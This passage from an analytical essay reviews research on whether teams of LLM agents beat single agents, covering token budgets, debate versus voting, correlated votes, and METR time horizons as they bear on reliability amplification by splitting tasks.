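Accuracy comparisons show whether these losses matter in practice. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Liu and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence from real agents. The experiments compared one agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralized team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team combines a coordinator with debate.

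| Tasks | One agent succeeds | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

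Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator then combines their reports. But in Minecraft crafting, each move depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe, which took a single lookup, and another to the inventory, which every agent could see, so only the third agent did anything useful.

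Kim and colleagues say that every system used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but the budgets may not have been equal. They also report that the teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent, and their figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that the centralized teams used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra computation. The losses are more convincing, because those teams did worse despite apparently using more tokens.

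Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The office tasks don't fit this rule well, since teams of debating agents did slightly better there than a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time. The term for the rule in the statistical model also stops being significant when the researchers account for similarities between results from the same benchmark. If the rule does hold, it would be a problem for reliability amplification, which starts with agents that are almost always right.

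The independent teams did worst on five of the six sets of tasks, but their results are weak evidence about how well voting works. Their systems joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, so a majority could not overrule a mistake.

### The same number of thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set a stricter limit. They gave every system the same maximum number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model writes as it reasons before answering. A single agent could use all of them, while the members of a team had to share. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets that require several facts per question. Averaged over four models and both sets, the accuracies were:

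| Thinking tokens | One agent | Agents in sequence | Debate | Independent copies, judge picks an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

In the table, splitting work seems to lower performance in two separate ways. Agents that work in sequence, each on one step of a plan, lose about four percentage points at both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, so more thinking doesn't make up for what they lose in planning and passing messages. Independent copies lose 8.5 points at 1,000 tokens but only 0.6 at 10,000, so most of their loss comes from having fewer tokens to think with.

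The last column is the closest of these to a measurement of Δ. By interpolation, the independent copies do about as well as a single agent with a fifth of their total budget. That is a much larger loss than the factor of 1.5 assumed earlier for discussion, but the two aren't quite comparable. Christiano's agents run in parallel and each gets the full time, so adding copies increases the total budget without reducing the time each one has to think. A developer with a fixed budget has to count both the number of copies and the time each one runs. The one-fifth figure is also rough, because the limit was a maximum and models often stopped before they reached it.

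At 10,000 tokens, each copy has plenty of room, but choosing among the copies' answers is no more accurate than asking one agent. This fits the earlier finding that when a vote on MuSiQue fails, usually none of the agents has the right answer.

Tran and Kiela also examined what went wrong when Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,000 tokens for each MuSiQue question. The single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124, the team had written down the right answer while reasoning but left it out of the final reply. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities per question, which helped it find some answers that the single agent missed but also led it away from others.

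When the researchers replaced 30% of the tokens in the text the agents had to read with random ones, the single agent was still ahead of the sequential team. When they replaced 70%, the team was clearly better, perhaps because checking the text in steps made it easier to separate useful information from noise. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

The result is similar when the total number of model calls is held equal. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares one agent with a team whose members have separate roles. The team scored 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. With two to three times as much computation, the team tied the single agent at 73.9%.

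### Reading leaves less room to think

Debate costs more than independent voting because agents have to read each other's messages. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study systems where reading and thinking share a fixed limit of W tokens. If the question takes up q tokens and each message m, an agent in a debate among n agents has

W − q − (n − 1)m

tokens left to think with, apart from a small fixed overhead. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a question of 200 and messages of 300, an agent in a group of three has 1,200 tokens left. In a group of six, it has only 300. Agents that vote without reading each other's answers keep 1,800 each, however many there are.

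Nguyen and colleagues limited single agents to different lengths of reasoning and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve rather than falling in proportion to the tokens lost. Accuracy is near zero when the limit is too short for a solution, rises steeply around the length that a solution needs, and then levels off. Discussion therefore barely reduces accuracy when agents have plenty of tokens left for reasoning, but reduces it to near zero when it pushes them below the steep part of the curve.

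Larger groups have to justify this loss with better votes. If the votes of any two agents have correlation ρ, then n votes are worth about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.2, three agents are worth 2.1 independent votes and six are worth 3. In the example, going from three agents to six thus gains less than one independent vote and costs each agent 900 tokens of thinking. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on school maths problems, the theory puts the best group size at about five in one tight setting. Eight agents had too little room left, and their accuracy collapsed.

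The researchers then compared debate with *self-consistency*, a vote among independent answers from the same model. They tested five models on four reasoning tasks, with various token limits and group sizes. Self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The difference was largest under tight token limits and nearly disappeared under loose ones.

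This suggests that agents should skip the discussion whenever code can compare their answers. It is weaker evidence about the open-ended tasks for which Christiano proposed the discussion.

### When good agents talk each other out of the right answer

Many reports of successful teams compare them with a single run of one agent, so the gain may come simply from making more calls. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) collects results from nine studies to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra calls. A team beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat a vote or another baseline that used several samples. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines with several samples or a matched budget.

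One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, separates the effect of discussion from that of voting. On average over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run was right 67.0% of the time and a vote of five runs was right 74.7% of the time. When the same five agents went on to debate, accuracy fell to 71.5%, which undid about 40% of the gain from voting. The debate also used more compute than the vote.

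Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple condition for when this happens. Suppose that in one round of discussion, each wrong agent becomes right with probability u and each right agent becomes wrong with probability v. If a share p of the agents is right at the start, discussion lowers accuracy when more agents switch from right to wrong than the reverse, that is, when pv > (1 − p)u. Rearranging gives

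p > u/(u + v)

If discussion corrects a wrong agent 30% of the time (u) and misleads a right agent 5% of the time (v), the threshold above which it lowers accuracy is 86%. Agents that start out right 60% of the time improve to 69% after one round, but agents that start at 99% fall to 94%. With u still at 30%, agents at 99% avoid losing accuracy only if discussion misleads a right agent at most 0.3% of the time.

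The condition treats u and v as constants, which is probably too pessimistic for reliable agents. When an agent and its two partners are all right, as they usually are at 99% accuracy, the agent has little reason to change its mind. But the calculation still shows a risk that Christiano's scheme has to control. Discussion helps weak agents because they have many errors to correct, but reliable agents have so few that even rare cases of an agent being talked out of a right answer can outweigh the corrections.

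Letting agents share evidence doesn't guarantee that they will use it well, even when each has information that the others lack and discussion should be most useful. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, agents that each saw part of the evidence debated a question with four possible answers. They did worse than random guessing and worse than agents that received messages about unrelated content.

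### How much reliability a shorter task buys

Splitting also directly improves reliability, because each agent gets a shorter task. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures how a model's success rate depends on task length, defined as the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

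If failures occurred at a constant rate of λ per hour, a task of t hours would succeed with probability e^(−λt). The 50% horizon would be ln(2)/λ and the 80% horizon ln(1.25)/λ, so the 80% horizon would always be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes and its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours. The ratio is at most 0.19, so shortening a task from 16 hours raises reliability less than it would if the failure rate were constant.

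The effect on a divided task is considerable. Suppose someone splits a sixteen-hour task into five equal parts and every part has to succeed:

| | One part succeeds | All five succeed | All five succeed with a majority of three on each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 87% | 50% | 79% |
| METR's two horizons | about 80% | 33% | 58% |

If the failure rate is constant, splitting a task does not by itself change the success rate. With METR's figures, however, splitting lowers the success rate from 50% to 33%, and a vote of three on each part only just makes up for this, if failures are independent.

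METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A longer true 50% horizon would make the ratio even smaller. The figures would fit a constant rate only if the 80% horizon were more than five hours. METR also measured GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026, but does not consider the result robust.

A more serious limitation is that METR's short tasks are separate from its long ones, not parts of them. Some short tasks may be hard for the model, and averaging over tasks of different difficulty always makes success fall more slowly with length than it would on any one task with a constant failure rate. If this explains the low ratio, voting will be least effective on the hard parts, which need it most, because copies will tend to fail on them together.

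A developer could check this by running each part several times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to compare 15 models on two benchmarks. They found that two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, and named consistency as one of the main weaknesses. Their consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds. Low consistency is a problem for someone who runs an agent once, but it is encouraging for voting because it means some failures vary from run to run.

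Splitting work into very short tasks can make each one reliable enough for voting to work well, but it requires many handoffs. If the odds of success fall as a fixed power of task length, METR's two horizons imply that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes or less. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the two measured points. Sixteen hours of work would then take about 230 parts. If failures were independent, a majority vote among three copies on each part would complete the whole task 93% of the time. But if agents misunderstood one instruction in sixteen, as Rong He estimates, about fourteen of the 230 parts would address the wrong problem. Voting would not help where the instruction was at fault, because all three copies would receive the same instruction.
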